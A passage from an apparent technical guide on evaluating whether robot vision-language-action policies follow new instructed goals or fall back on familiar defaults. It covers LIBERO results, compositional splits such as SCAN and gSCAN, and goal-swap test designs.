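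In the LIBERO results, counting demonstrations had mixed success at predicting the default goal. All ten Spatial tasks and one Goal task put a bowl on a plate, for a total of 11 of the 40 tasks across the four suites. This was also the most common default for π0.5, Evo-1 and Fast-WAM. All three were probably trained on the four suites together, though the documentation for this Fast-WAM checkpoint does not confirm it. A tester who counted only the Goal demonstrations would not have predicted this default, so the prediction depends on which scenes the tester considers similar enough to include.

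Demonstration counts predict the default goal less well for the two GR00T checkpoints. The new fine-tune used 20 demonstrations of each Goal task, yet two tasks accounted for 97 of its 126 completions without an instruction. It started from a checkpoint already trained on the Long suite, which may have left a preference that the Goal counts don't reflect. The official checkpoint was trained on the full Goal data, where the counts are only slightly uneven. *Beyond the Majority* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 47 demonstrations for putting the bowl on the cabinet and 45 for putting the wine bottle there. Such a small difference can hardly explain why the bowl task made up about half of the official checkpoint's completions.

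A cue that perfectly identifies the task in the training data may still have little or no effect on the agent. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes fine-tuning OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a square in the corner of every training image, colored differently for each task. When the instructions were unreadable, the robot completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes, compared with 3% to 6% for a robot trained without squares. The paper's explanation is that the pretrained model could already use the instructions, so training did little to make it learn the squares. Counting is therefore best used to suggest likely defaults, which the tester can then check by running the agent.

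### When the new goal is meaningful

The main limitation of testing without an instruction is that the agent's default may be different when it receives a meaningful new goal. A held-out goal usually contains familiar words, some of which may point to a particular training task, while an empty string gives the agent no hint about what to do.

Suppose π0.5 receives the instruction "put the wine bottle on the plate" in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, which is not one of the ten training tasks. It may put the bowl on the plate, the task it does most often without an instruction. It may also put the bottle on the rack, because a training instruction starts with "put the wine bottle on the". The second outcome is plausible because OpenVLA-OFT succeeds with incomplete sentences, and a robot that can recognize a familiar task from a few words may do so even when the rest of the sentence describes a different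 task.

Jang and colleagues gave the GR00T checkpoints impossible commands about objects in the scene, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", which fall between nonsense and an achievable new goal. The new fine-tune still completed one of the ten training tasks in 61.0% of episodes and the official checkpoint in 73.0%, so both often did something familiar even when the text was meaningful. The checkpoints differed in which task they performed, and the researchers do not settle why. When given the instruction for another training task, both carried it out in over 90% of episodes, so a robot with a strong default in the absence of an instruction may still follow language.

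Chen and colleagues' experiment has an advantage here, because their robots favored the frequent task when given a meaningful instruction for the rare one. But that instruction was part of training, so the result may not hold for a held-out goal. For "put the wine bottle on the plate", the tester should treat both the bowl on the plate and the bottle on the rack as possible defaults, and keep checking all the scene's goals in case the robot does something else.

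## Choosing goals the agent was not trained on

"Put the wine bottle on the plate" is new to π0.5 only as a combination, because LIBERO-Goal has tasks that move the bottle and a task that puts something on the plate. Held-out goals can be new in other ways, and an agent can fail at each kind for different reasons. The table orders these kinds roughly by how much is new. Its examples involve a robot that has practiced putting the bowl on the plate and the cup in the sink, always with a spoon lying on the table.

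| What is new | Example | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | "Set the bowl down on the dish" | The robot depends on the exact words from training |
| The target, an object that was always present but never a target | "Put the spoon on the plate" | It ignores the word, cannot match it to the spoon, or never learned to grip a spoon |
| The object's place | The bowl and cup have changed places | It goes to the remembered place, or cannot handle the new one |
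| The combination | "Put the cup on the plate" | It carries out a familiar combination, or cannot join the two parts |
| The object itself | "Put the lemon on the plate" | It does not recognize a lemon, cannot grip one, or prefers a familiar object |

It helps to change one thing at a time. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) focuses on such "atomic" changes. Going from "pick up the plate" to "push the cup" is not atomic because both the verb and the object change, so if the agent failed, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

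### Rewording the instruction

Watts and Cui (2026) report in *Rephrase Before You Act* that π0.5 turned on a stove in every episode when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". The robot clearly had the skill, but it may not have connected "hot plate" with the stove, or the word "plate" may have led it toward another training task. A tester cannot distinguish these explanations from the success rate alone. Watts and Cui also searched for the best phrasing of each task, and changing only the phrasing nearly closed a 21-point gap between tasks inside and outside the training distribution. A tester who tries only one wording of a held-out goal may therefore mistake a language problem for a preference for an old goal.

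The problem may lie in the part of the model that produces actions. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a policy on standard and reworded instructions under otherwise identical conditions. Replacing a single internal feature during the reworded runs raised success from 60% to 96%. The policy had extracted the task from the new wording, but its action module did not use that information correctly.

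*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested released models on reworded LIBERO instructions without further training, and their success ranged from 51% to 82%. But a high score is hard to interpret, because rewording has no effect on a model that ignores its instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* found that models were insensitive to language and gave this explanation.

### Whether the required action changes

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sorts test changes by whether they change the action needed for success. A *nuisance* change, such as a rewording or a new color, leaves that action the same, while a *counterfactual* change, such as swapping two objects or naming a different target, requires a different one.

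To show why this matters, they describe an idealized agent that uses its instruction only to look up a familiar behavior. Given an instruction ℓ, it finds the nearest training instruction,

k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j)),

where f represents an instruction as numbers and d measures distance. It then does what it learned to do for that instruction. Write a*(s, ℓ) for the action that success requires in scene s. When a test changes (s, ℓ) to (s′, ℓ′), two indicators describe the change:

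Δ_k = 1[k(ℓ′) ≠ k(ℓ)],  Δ_a = 1[a*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a*(s, ℓ)].

Suppose we replace the original instruction, "put the bowl on the plate", with a new one. Δ_k is 1 if the lookup agent switches to another familiar behavior, and Δ_a is 1 if the new task requires a different action.

| Δ_k | Δ_a | Example | What the lookup agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Place the bowl on the plate" | Repeats the old behavior and succeeds |
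| 1 | 0 | A rewording that resembles another training instruction | Does another task and fails |
| 0 | 1 | The bowl and cup change places | Repeats the old behavior and takes the cup |
| 1 | 1 | "Put the cup on the plate", matched to "put the cup in the sink" | Puts the cup in the sink and fails |

If Δ_a is 0, a lookup agent can always succeed by matching the wording correctly. Success therefore shows that the agent recognized an old task, not that it can pursue a new one. If Δ_a is 1 and no familiar behavior satisfies the new goal, no lookup agent can succeed.

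The new goal must require behavior the agent has not practiced. Changing the instruction from "put the bowl on the plate" to "put the cup in the sink" changes the required action, but the robot has practiced both. The GR00T checkpoints, for example, followed instructions for other training tasks despite their default behaviors.

Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates (%) for π0.5, then GR00T, each measured over 500 episodes.

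| Suite | Unchanged | Reworded | New appearance | Objects exchanged | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 / 93.6 | 98.0 / 88.8 | 98.0 / 93.0 | 46.6 / 1.2 | 53.0 / 51.4 |
| Object | 98.6 / 95.6 | 99.0 / 97.6 | 94.4 / 86.0 | 18.2 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 9.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 / 94.2 | 94.6 / 93.8 | 88.8 / 76.0 | 34.2 / 2.2 | 21.2 / 10.0 |
| Long | 91.8 / 89.0 | 90.8 / 88.4 | 66.8 / 54.6 | 9.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 10.2 |

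π0.5 averages 96% on rewordings and 27% when objects change places. Averaging all four kinds of change would give it a "robustness" score of about 59%, which describes none of them well. A real robot arm that had learned from 400 demonstrations in one layout showed the same gap, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials with reworded instructions and 3 of 40 with objects in unseen positions.

A change to the scene can be too small to require a meaningfully different action. When Chen and colleagues moved the target object by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 episodes, because it adjusts familiar movements by sight. When they swapped the target with another object, π0.5 repeated its original behavior in 25 of 30 episodes. When they combined the two changes, it took the wrong object in all nine episodes, tracking it smoothly to its shifted position. A tester who had only shifted objects would have wrongly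 concluded that π0.5 finds whichever object it is told to find.

An old behavior can also satisfy the success condition for a new goal. In one test of π0.5, the new instruction described the bowl's location differently, but putting the bowl on the plate could still count as success. People who watched 381 episodes with various changes judged that π0.5 did something familiar in 69% of them. When this test and the 10 cm shift were left out, the share rose to 87% of the remaining 291 episodes.

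### New is not the same as difficult

*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed one factor at a time in LIBERO training tasks and ran 200 episodes for each kind of change. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Original tasks | New destination | New target object | Unseen object | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 34.5 | 6.5 |
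| π0.5 | 94.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 28.0 | 0.0 |

All three models did better with an object they had never seen than with a familiar object in a new role. One plausible reason is that an unseen object can be placed where the old target was, so the familiar movement still works. When the new target is a familiar object, the robot has to ignore its usual target. A tester should therefore place an unseen object where the old movement won't reach it, and keep the old target in view.

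The scores still mix two kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of success at a stage of the task as

Pr(S) = Pr(B) · Pr(S | B),

where B means that the robot gets to the right object or destination. A score of 25% could come from a robot that goes to the right place a quarter of the time and never fumbles, or from one that always goes there and usually fumbles.

An agent asked to pick up an unseen object may do so or may grasp a different one. In real-robot trials reported in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts with seen objects and 11 of 20 with unseen ones. It sometimes failed to pick up the right object and sometimes grasped another. In cluttered scenes it often confused objects of similar color, such as an eggplant and a grape. This confusion may reflect poor recognition rather than a preference for another goal.

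### Compositional splits from SCAN to gSCAN

Combinations of known parts are especially useful for testing goal pursuit, because training can show that the agent handles each part. A *compositional split* trains an agent on some combinations and tests it on others. Lake and Baroni did this in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network must translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump.

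When the SCAN commands were split at random, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When networks were instead trained on "jump" only by itself, alongside every combination of the other verbs, the best one got only 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, apparently because the networks had already produced left turns for commands like "walk left". A tester therefore needs to check that the action, as well as the wording, was held out. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. SCAN also has no scene, so there is no familiar object to distract the agent.

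*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) added a scene, a grid of rooms that the agent moves through while following instructions from a small artificial language with 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible sentences. The simplest of the 19 levels has one object in a room, so the agent can ignore the instruction, as in LIBERO's one-task scenes. Another level adds distractors, so the agent needs the instruction. BabyAI mainly measured how much training data agents need.

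*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces gSCAN, in which an agent carries out commands among colored shapes on a grid. In one test, the agent had to go to a red square. Red squares had often appeared in the background during training but had never been the target, although the agent had learned about other red objects and squares of other colors. The standard network averaged 23.5%, with large differences between runs. On commands that included "red square" without a size, it scored 8.5%, which is worse than the 16.7% expected from picking an object at random.

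Other gSCAN results show why the kind of failure matters. When the target was to the southwest, a direction missing from training, the network never produced a correct route. Yet its attention was on the right cell, and it ended in the correct row or column 63% of the time, so it seems to have identified the target but been unable to reach it. The network did well on a held-out combination of verb and object, scoring 92.5% on pushing a heavy square that it had only pulled in training.

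A split can be easier than its designer intended. In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) examined gSCAN's test of the new phrase "yellow square" and found that the agent needed both words in only 62.7% of the examples. In the rest, the scene contained no other yellow object or no other square, so one word was enough. Color alone identified the target in 26.6% of the examples.

The chance rate also varied with the command. In one gSCAN split, the network had to find "the small circle" when the circle was a size never described as small in training. It scored 53% when the command included the color. This is close to chance, because those scenes always contained two circles of the named color, so guessing between them gives 50%.

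Qiu, Hu and colleagues later found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021) that a general-purpose Transformer performed strongly on most of the splits. Failure on a compositional split, like a default goal, is therefore specific to the agent tested.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) used a compositional split to test a simulated robot arm. An apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker were on a tabletop with five small regions, and the instruction named the object to grasp. Each object appeared in three of the regions during training and in the other two during testing. Every object and region was therefore familiar, and the movement was no harder than before. The table shows SmolVLA's results.

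| Outcome | Seen pairings | Held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the named object at the end | 44% | 0% |
| Within 5 cm of the named object at the end | 100% | 2% |
| Grasped any object at some point | 57% | 31% |

A weak grip cannot explain the fall from 100% to 2%, since approaching a mug does not require gripping it. Random choice cannot explain it either, because an arm that always ended at a randomly chosen object would be near the named one about 20% of the time. The robot may have gone only to places where it had seen the named object before. If it reached the named object in all three familiar regions, though, it must have learned more than one place per object.

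The evidence that SmolVLA fell back on a familiar goal is less direct. The robot still grasped objects in 31% of episodes, probably the wrong ones, but the measure does not record which objects it grasped, so it cannot show whether SmolVLA had a default object or went to a default place and took whatever was there.

Emukpere and colleagues also built a ladder of increasingly varied placements. They trained and tested SmolVLA separately at each level.

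| Where each object can be | Success | Reached named object | Grasped any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| Its own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 93% | 48% |
| Its own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 100% | 50% |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm table | 2% | 4% | 12% |

The small rise from 37% to 41% may be due to training data, because the model for the larger regions was trained on 1,000 demonstrations and the other on 500. At both levels, the arm nearly always reached the named object but often failed to grasp it, which is a failure of skill. The arm could also have found the object by going to its usual region, without recognizing it.

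When objects could be placed anywhere, the arm rarely got near the right one, even with 100,000 demonstrations. Emukpere and colleagues attribute such failures to difficulty choosing the target, since success rose from 2% to 15% when only one object was on the table. But 15% is still very low, so many of the failures must have occurred because the arm couldn't do the task. The held-out pairings are better evidence about goals because they break the link between object and place without making the task physically harder.

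### Working out a small split

*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na et al., 2026) defines a compositional test exactly. A task is a sequence of operations g_1, …, g_K, such as picking and placing, each paired with an entity e_k, such as a cube or a plate. Let C be the set of combinations (e_1, …, e_K) in the training data. A new combination qualifies if it is not in C but every pair (g_k, e_k) appears in some demonstration. The same approach works for a grid of verbs and objects.

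| | Bowl | Cup | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Train | Hold out | Train |
| Push | Train | Train | Hold out |
| Tip over | Hold out | Train | Train |

*Every part must appear in training.* Here each verb and each object appears twice. Three training cells, such as "lift the bowl", "push the cup" and "tip over the bottle", would be enough to cover all the parts. But each verb would go with only one object, so the robot could learn all three tasks by reading only the verb or only the object. Yang and colleagues' introductory example has this weakness. The robot sees a yellow cube go on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, then has to put the yellow cube on the green plate. A failure might only mean that the robot never had a reason to read both colors in training.

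*Carrying out a familiar command must not also achieve a held-out goal.* With six training commands and three held-out goals, there are 18 pairs to check. If a cup counts as lifted whenever it leaves the table, a robot that had also learned to put the cup on a shelf could pass by doing that. It is safer to define final states that exclude each other: the cup is held above the table, stands upright at least 10 cm from where it started, or lies on its side on the table. The objects also need to be far enough apart that pushing one doesn't topple another.

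Goals that combine trained tasks should also be checked to make sure no trained behavior already achieves them. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a robot trained to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket, and separately to put orange juice there. "Put both the orange juice and the tomato sauce in the basket" is a sound held-out goal for this robot, but "Put the tomato sauce in the basket" is not, because the robot would achieve it by carrying out the old command for soup and sauce.

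*The tester must compute the chance rate.* All three objects should be present in every episode, and all three verbs should be possible for each. For a robot with perfect skill, the expected scores on the held-out cells are then:

| What the robot does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Picks a verb and an object at random | 1/9, or 11% |
| Follows the verb but picks an object at random | 1/3, or 33% |
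| Follows the object but picks a verb at random | 1/3, or 33% |
| Carries out one of the six training commands | 0% |

A score of 33% could therefore come from a robot that uses only half of its instruction. A robot that always falls back on training commands scores lower than one that guesses freely. If the robot succeeds at only 90% of its training tasks, its expected scores also drop, for example from 33% to about 30%.

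The grid can also provide a control for task difficulty. Its nine cells divide into three sets like the held-out one, each with one cell from every row and column. A tester with the resources to train three robots, each with a different set held out, can test every cell once as a new goal and twice as a familiar one. If the two robots that practiced tipping over the bowl can do it but the third cannot, the task is feasible and the difficulty lies in the new combination.

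### Leakage from pretraining

A goal held out from fine-tuning may not be new to the robot, because many VLAs have already been trained on large collections of robot recordings and on web data. When Xu and colleagues removed the large-scale robot pretraining from their policy, it did significantly worse with objects missing from the fine-tuning data, so its success with those objects had depended partly on that pretraining.

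The agent should already know what a lemon is, since it cannot pursue a goal it does not understand, but a test should be disqualified if the agent has practiced putting lemons on plates. After such practice, success can be misleading because the robot may be recalling an old task. Failure still counts, and a robot that takes the bowl despite earlier practice with the lemon gives even stronger evidence of a default.

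The tester should search the instructions from every stage of training for the held-out combination and its rewordings, including other suites used in the same fine-tuning. For new places, the tester should measure how far the test layouts are from the training layouts. Chen and colleagues did this to check whether the extra training layouts they had created revealed their test. For each test layout, they measured the average distance between its objects and those in the nearest added layout. The smallest average was 6.4 cm, and no test layout was as close to an added layout as ordinary test layouts usually are to the original demonstrations. In one Spatial task, however, the exchanged objects were that close when measured alone, so the tester should measure the target separately from the rest of the scene.

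Testers often can't search the pretraining data for the held-out goals because the data are unavailable. They can instead try those goals on the pretrained model before fine-tuning, although a failure may only mean that the model isn't yet adapted to the robot. Without the pretraining data, testers can accurately claim only that the goals were held out from fine-tuning.

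## Setting a new goal against a familiar one

In the central test, the tester makes both the default goal and a held-out goal achievable, then asks for the held-out one. For example, the tester tells the robot to "put the cup on the plate" at the same table used in training, with the bowl in its usual spot. Since nothing else has changed, only the instruction gives the robot a reason to go to the cup.

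### The fixed-scene goal swap

This kind of test is a *goal swap*, and it takes six steps.

1. Choose a scene in which the agent reliably achieves a default goal, such as putting the bowl on the plate.
2. Choose a held-out goal that is possible in the same scene and needs the same kind of movement.
3. Keep the default target visible and about as easy to reach as the new one.
4. Save a set of starting states and the random seeds, including the seed for the policy's own noise.
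5. Run the agent from each state twice, once with the familiar goal and once with the new one.
6. In both runs, record which object the gripper goes to and which of the scene's goals the agent completes.

The second step reduces the influence of skill on the result. If the new goal were to open a drawer, a robot that had never opened one would fail however well it followed instructions. Lifting a cup takes much the same movement as lifting a bowl, so a robot that is told to lift the cup but smoothly lifts the bowl has probably pursued the wrong target.

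The third step matters because, without the bowl, the arm may go to the cup for lack of anything else to grasp. *When Vision Overrides Language* found that models followed new instructions more often when the familiar object was removed from the scene.

Testers compare two runs from each starting state, one in which the robot is told to take the bowl and one in which it is told to take the cup. If it takes the named object both times, it has used its instruction. If it takes the bowl both times, it has either fallen back on its default or failed to tell the two objects apart. If it takes the cup both times, the tester has probably misjudged the default. Fixed random seeds make the runs easier to compare. With a physical robot, testers cannot restore a scene exactly, so they repeat each instruction many times and compare the totals.

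The sixth step depends on where the two goals diverge. In one real-robot scene from *When Vision Overrides Language*, the familiar task was to stack one cup on another, and the new tasks were to put the same cup on a plate or in a basket. Touching the cup fits all three goals, so only the destination distinguishes them. In another scene, the familiar task was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, π0.5 frequently added the banana as well. A tester who stopped the episode when the apple reached the tray would have counted it as following the instruction.

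### Robots that go to the familiar object

*When Vision Overrides Language* uses this design in its 50-task benchmark, LIBERO-CF. The 15 Spatial tasks target objects that were only background in training, the 10 Object tasks name a different object from the usual one, and the 10 Long tasks involve new targets and several steps. The other 15 tasks use objects that were absent from fine-tuning.

The researchers ran each model 50 times per task. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper touched the named object, then the percentage in which it touched the familiar one.

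| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Unseen objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 / 84.7 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 | 4.7 / 83.6 |
| π0 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 28.8 / 63.0 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 / 61.3 | 11.4 / 68.8 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 |

All three models usually touched the familiar object, and they were competent with it. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in 78.6% of episodes and the new one in 0.4%. π0.5 completed the old task in 60.9%, nearly as often as it touched the familiar object. It completed the new task in 13.2%, less than half as often as it touched the named object, so some of its failures on new goals came after it had touched the named object.

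Some pairs of numbers add up to more than 100 because an arm can touch both objects in one episode. In the Long tasks, π0.5 must have touched both in at least 10% of episodes. In the Spatial tasks, its grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object when it was given the familiar instruction, but were spread around both objects when the instruction was new. An instruction can therefore influence a policy without fully overriding its default behavior.

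Results also differed widely between suites, which the averages don't show. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of Spatial episodes, far more often than the newer π0.5. A fourth model, X-VLA, completed the new task in 47.6% of Long episodes and the old one in only 9.1%, though it behaved much like the others in the other suites. A tester who used only one suite could easily have misjudged either model.

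Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, reran π0.5 on three of the suites and got almost the same success rates. They counted only the first object the gripper closed on, which gave lower scores for going to the named object: 30.3% on Spatial, 7.4% on Object and 15.5% with unseen objects.

Results on physical robots were more varied. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and, in most scenes, one demonstration of each alternative. One scene had three identical white cups, and the familiar task was to pick up the middle one. The robot still picked up the middle cup in eight of ten trials when told to take the left one, and in seven of ten when told to take the right one. The cups need almost the same grip, so poor grasping skill probably doesn't explain the errors, but the robot may not have understood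 "left" and "right" well.

With three drink cans that differed only in appearance, the same model went to the named can in 19 of 20 trials with the less familiar instructions. In a third scene, corn cans stood on the table, on a plate and in a bowl, and the can on the table was the familiar target. When told to take the can on the plate or the one in the bowl, the robot made seven mistakes, and each time it took the other of those two. These mistakes look like confusion between "plate" and "bowl", so it would be wrong to count them as a return to the familiar target.

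The single demonstrations also mean that most of these goals were not strictly held out, which can greatly affect success rates. π0.5 succeeded in none of ten trials at putting the cup in the basket when it had no demonstrations of that task, in two when it had one demonstration, and in eight when it had two.

### Replacing only the target

The Object tasks in LIBERO-CF are close to an ideal swap because every instruction is to pick up an object and place it in the basket. Jiang and colleagues tested four policies on these tasks. Each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes contains six objects, and they replaced the original target's name with each of the other five in turn. They also built six real scenes with the same six objects in different layouts. They counted an arm as going to an object if it made a committed approach or tried to manipulate it.

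| Setting | Model | Went to named object | Completed task with it | Went to original object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | Fast-WAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
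| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the simulated results. LIBERO-Object has a training task for each of these objects, so the policies had trained on picking up the named object in another scene and putting it in the same basket. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, the two world-action models, did no better than the VLAs. π0.5's 13.0% is close to its 11.4% in LIBERO-CF, though the two studies used different measures.

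Only the pairing of instruction and scene is new in these goals. The robot was trained on the instruction "Pick up the milk and place it in the basket" and learned a movement to go with it, so either the scene or the instruction could have led the arm to the wrong object.

### Why swaps between trained goals prove little

A similar-looking experiment gave the opposite result. Jang and colleagues kept the starting state and seeds fixed in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen and gave two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints the instruction for a different training task. The new fine-tune completed the instructed task in 92.0% of episodes and the official checkpoint in 96.0%, almost exactly their usual success rates. They completed the task normally paired with the starting state in 0.5% and 0.0% of episodes, respectively.

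The instruction clearly caused this. When started from the same states with an empty instruction, the checkpoints completed those tasks in only 3.0% and 5.0% of episodes. The new fine-tune completed the named task only with the instruction from 179 starting states, and only without it from one.

Yet the result is weak evidence about new goals, because the checkpoints had practiced all ten tasks in that kitchen and a lookup agent would pass too. In the LIBERO-Object scenes, where training had linked each layout to one target, Jiang and colleagues' GR00T N1.7 went to the named object in 1.3% of trials. The checkpoints differ, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports the same contrast between the two suites for OpenVLA-OFT.

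A trained swap is still a useful control. If a robot fails it, the robot isn't using its instructions in that scene even when it knows both tasks, so we should expect it to fail on a held-out goal there too. If it passes the trained swap but fails a held-out one, the novelty of the goal must matter. The tester can increase that novelty gradually, starting with a goal the robot practiced in this scene, then one it practiced only elsewhere, and finally one it never practiced.

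### Scenes without a usual target

Policies can also learn to go to the named object among several plausible ones. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark where every scene has at least two feasible goals and the instruction matches only one. In one type of task, the target stands among five objects of other categories, so an arm that picked at random would be right a sixth of the time. Another type has two distractors of the same category that differ in color, size, shape or material. A third has one distractor and an instruction such as "pick the cup left of the bowl".

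Four policies were fine-tuned on small datasets of 100 episodes per task, balanced so that each object appeared about equally often. π0.5 reached the named object more often than the other policies did when the instruction gave a category or an attribute. It did nearly as well with target categories absent from the fine-tuning data as with those in it. GR00T N1.7 often reached the right object but rarely lifted it, which is a failure of skill.

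The model that mostly took the familiar object in LIBERO-CF can select targets by name after different training. A likely reason is that no single object was the usual target in a scene, so the policy had to use the instruction. But this also makes the benchmark an easier test than one that sets a new goal against a strong default. In the split with new target categories, the distractors also came from new categories, so no nearby object had been a target in training.

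### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

A robot that takes the wrong object may be using a *scene shortcut*, repeating what it learned to do in that scene. It may instead be using an *instruction shortcut*, where it responds to the instruction by recalling where it learned to find the named object and going there, even if a different object is there now.

Suppose a robot learned in training to fetch ketchup from place A in one scene and milk from place B in another. The tester can move the ketchup to a new place C, put another object at A, and still ask for ketchup. Alternatively, the tester can leave the ketchup scene unchanged and ask for the milk, which is at C in that scene, with a carton of juice at B. The table shows where the arm should go in each case.

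| Test | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut | Faithful pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene, "ketchup" | A | A | A |
| Ketchup moved, "ketchup" | A | A | C |
| Original scene, "milk" | A, taking the ketchup | B, taking the juice | C, taking the milk |

The test in the first row can't distinguish the three explanations. Moving the object shows whether the robot finds it by sight, but it doesn't distinguish the two shortcuts, because both lead to A. Asking for another object distinguishes all three if each predicts a different place. If the milk's training place were also A, both shortcuts would lead to the ketchup. If the milk already stood at B, a robot with an instruction shortcut would get it right. In such scenes, the tester can also move objects until the three explanations predict different places.

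Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on six VLAs, including π0-FAST (a variant of π0) and TurboVLA (a small model built for speed). They used five LIBERO-Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. For the second test, they chose scenes with three distinct places. The table shows the number of episodes.

| Model | Episodes per test | Object moved: at its training place | Object moved: on the object | Other object requested: at the scene's usual place | Other object requested: at that object's training place | Other object requested: on that object |
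|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first five models looked nearly identical when the researchers moved the object, but they differed when asked for another object. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always went to the scene's usual place, and SmolVLA usually did. The two π0 models went almost exclusively to the place where they had learned to find the newly named object. π0.5 mostly did the same but sometimes went to the scene's usual place, so one policy can have both shortcuts. The gripper closed first on the requested object in only two of the 1,000 episodes in which the researchers asked for another object.

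π0.5's 42 successes with moved objects may overstate its use of sight. In 14 of them the object stood at the other of the two places where LIBERO-Object puts its training targets, so the arm may have gone there out of habit. Excluding those leaves 28.

This makes the target-replacement results harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues tried every other object in each scene, and with only two training places, the named object must often have shared its place with the original target. In those cases, an instruction shortcut would have sent the arm to the original target, just as a scene shortcut would. This probably doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because π0.5's shares for the named and original objects add up to 99.5% in Jiang and colleagues' test, which leaves almost no trials for a third object. If many of the replacements had distinct training places, Zhang and colleagues' results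 would predict far more such trials. Differences in checkpoints or scoring may explain the remaining discrepancy.

To check what causes the instruction shortcut, Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside π0.5. The instruction reaches the action-producing part of the network both directly and through image features that already incorporate the words. In 200 episodes with moved objects, the unmodified policy reached the object 29 times on the stricter count. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the policy still reached the object 199 times out of 200.

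They then fed a second object's instruction into the direct route alone, leaving the original request for orange juice in the image route. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper first closed at the second object's training place, where it never closed otherwise. This is good evidence that the direct route carries remembered places. It also means π0.5 can sometimes locate the named object and still reach for the old place. Some methods for steering policies exploit this.

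How far a target is moved affects the result. In a separate test in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, with the old places left empty, π0.5 reached every target moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved farther. Over the same distances, π0-FAST's success rate fell from 80% to 50% to 3%. As with the 10 cm shifts in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, an agent using a shortcut can still succeed when the move is small, so a tester should move objects by more than 30 cm where the table allows it.

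The shortcuts are also weaker in some suites. With the standard position changes, π0.5 reached the moved target in 22.0% of LIBERO-Object episodes but 75.8% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. An instruction shortcut also relies on a place the robot learned to associate with an instruction. If the new target is a spoon that was never a target in training, the tester has to guess which training instruction the robot will treat as similar before predicting where it will go.

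### Changing the goal during an episode

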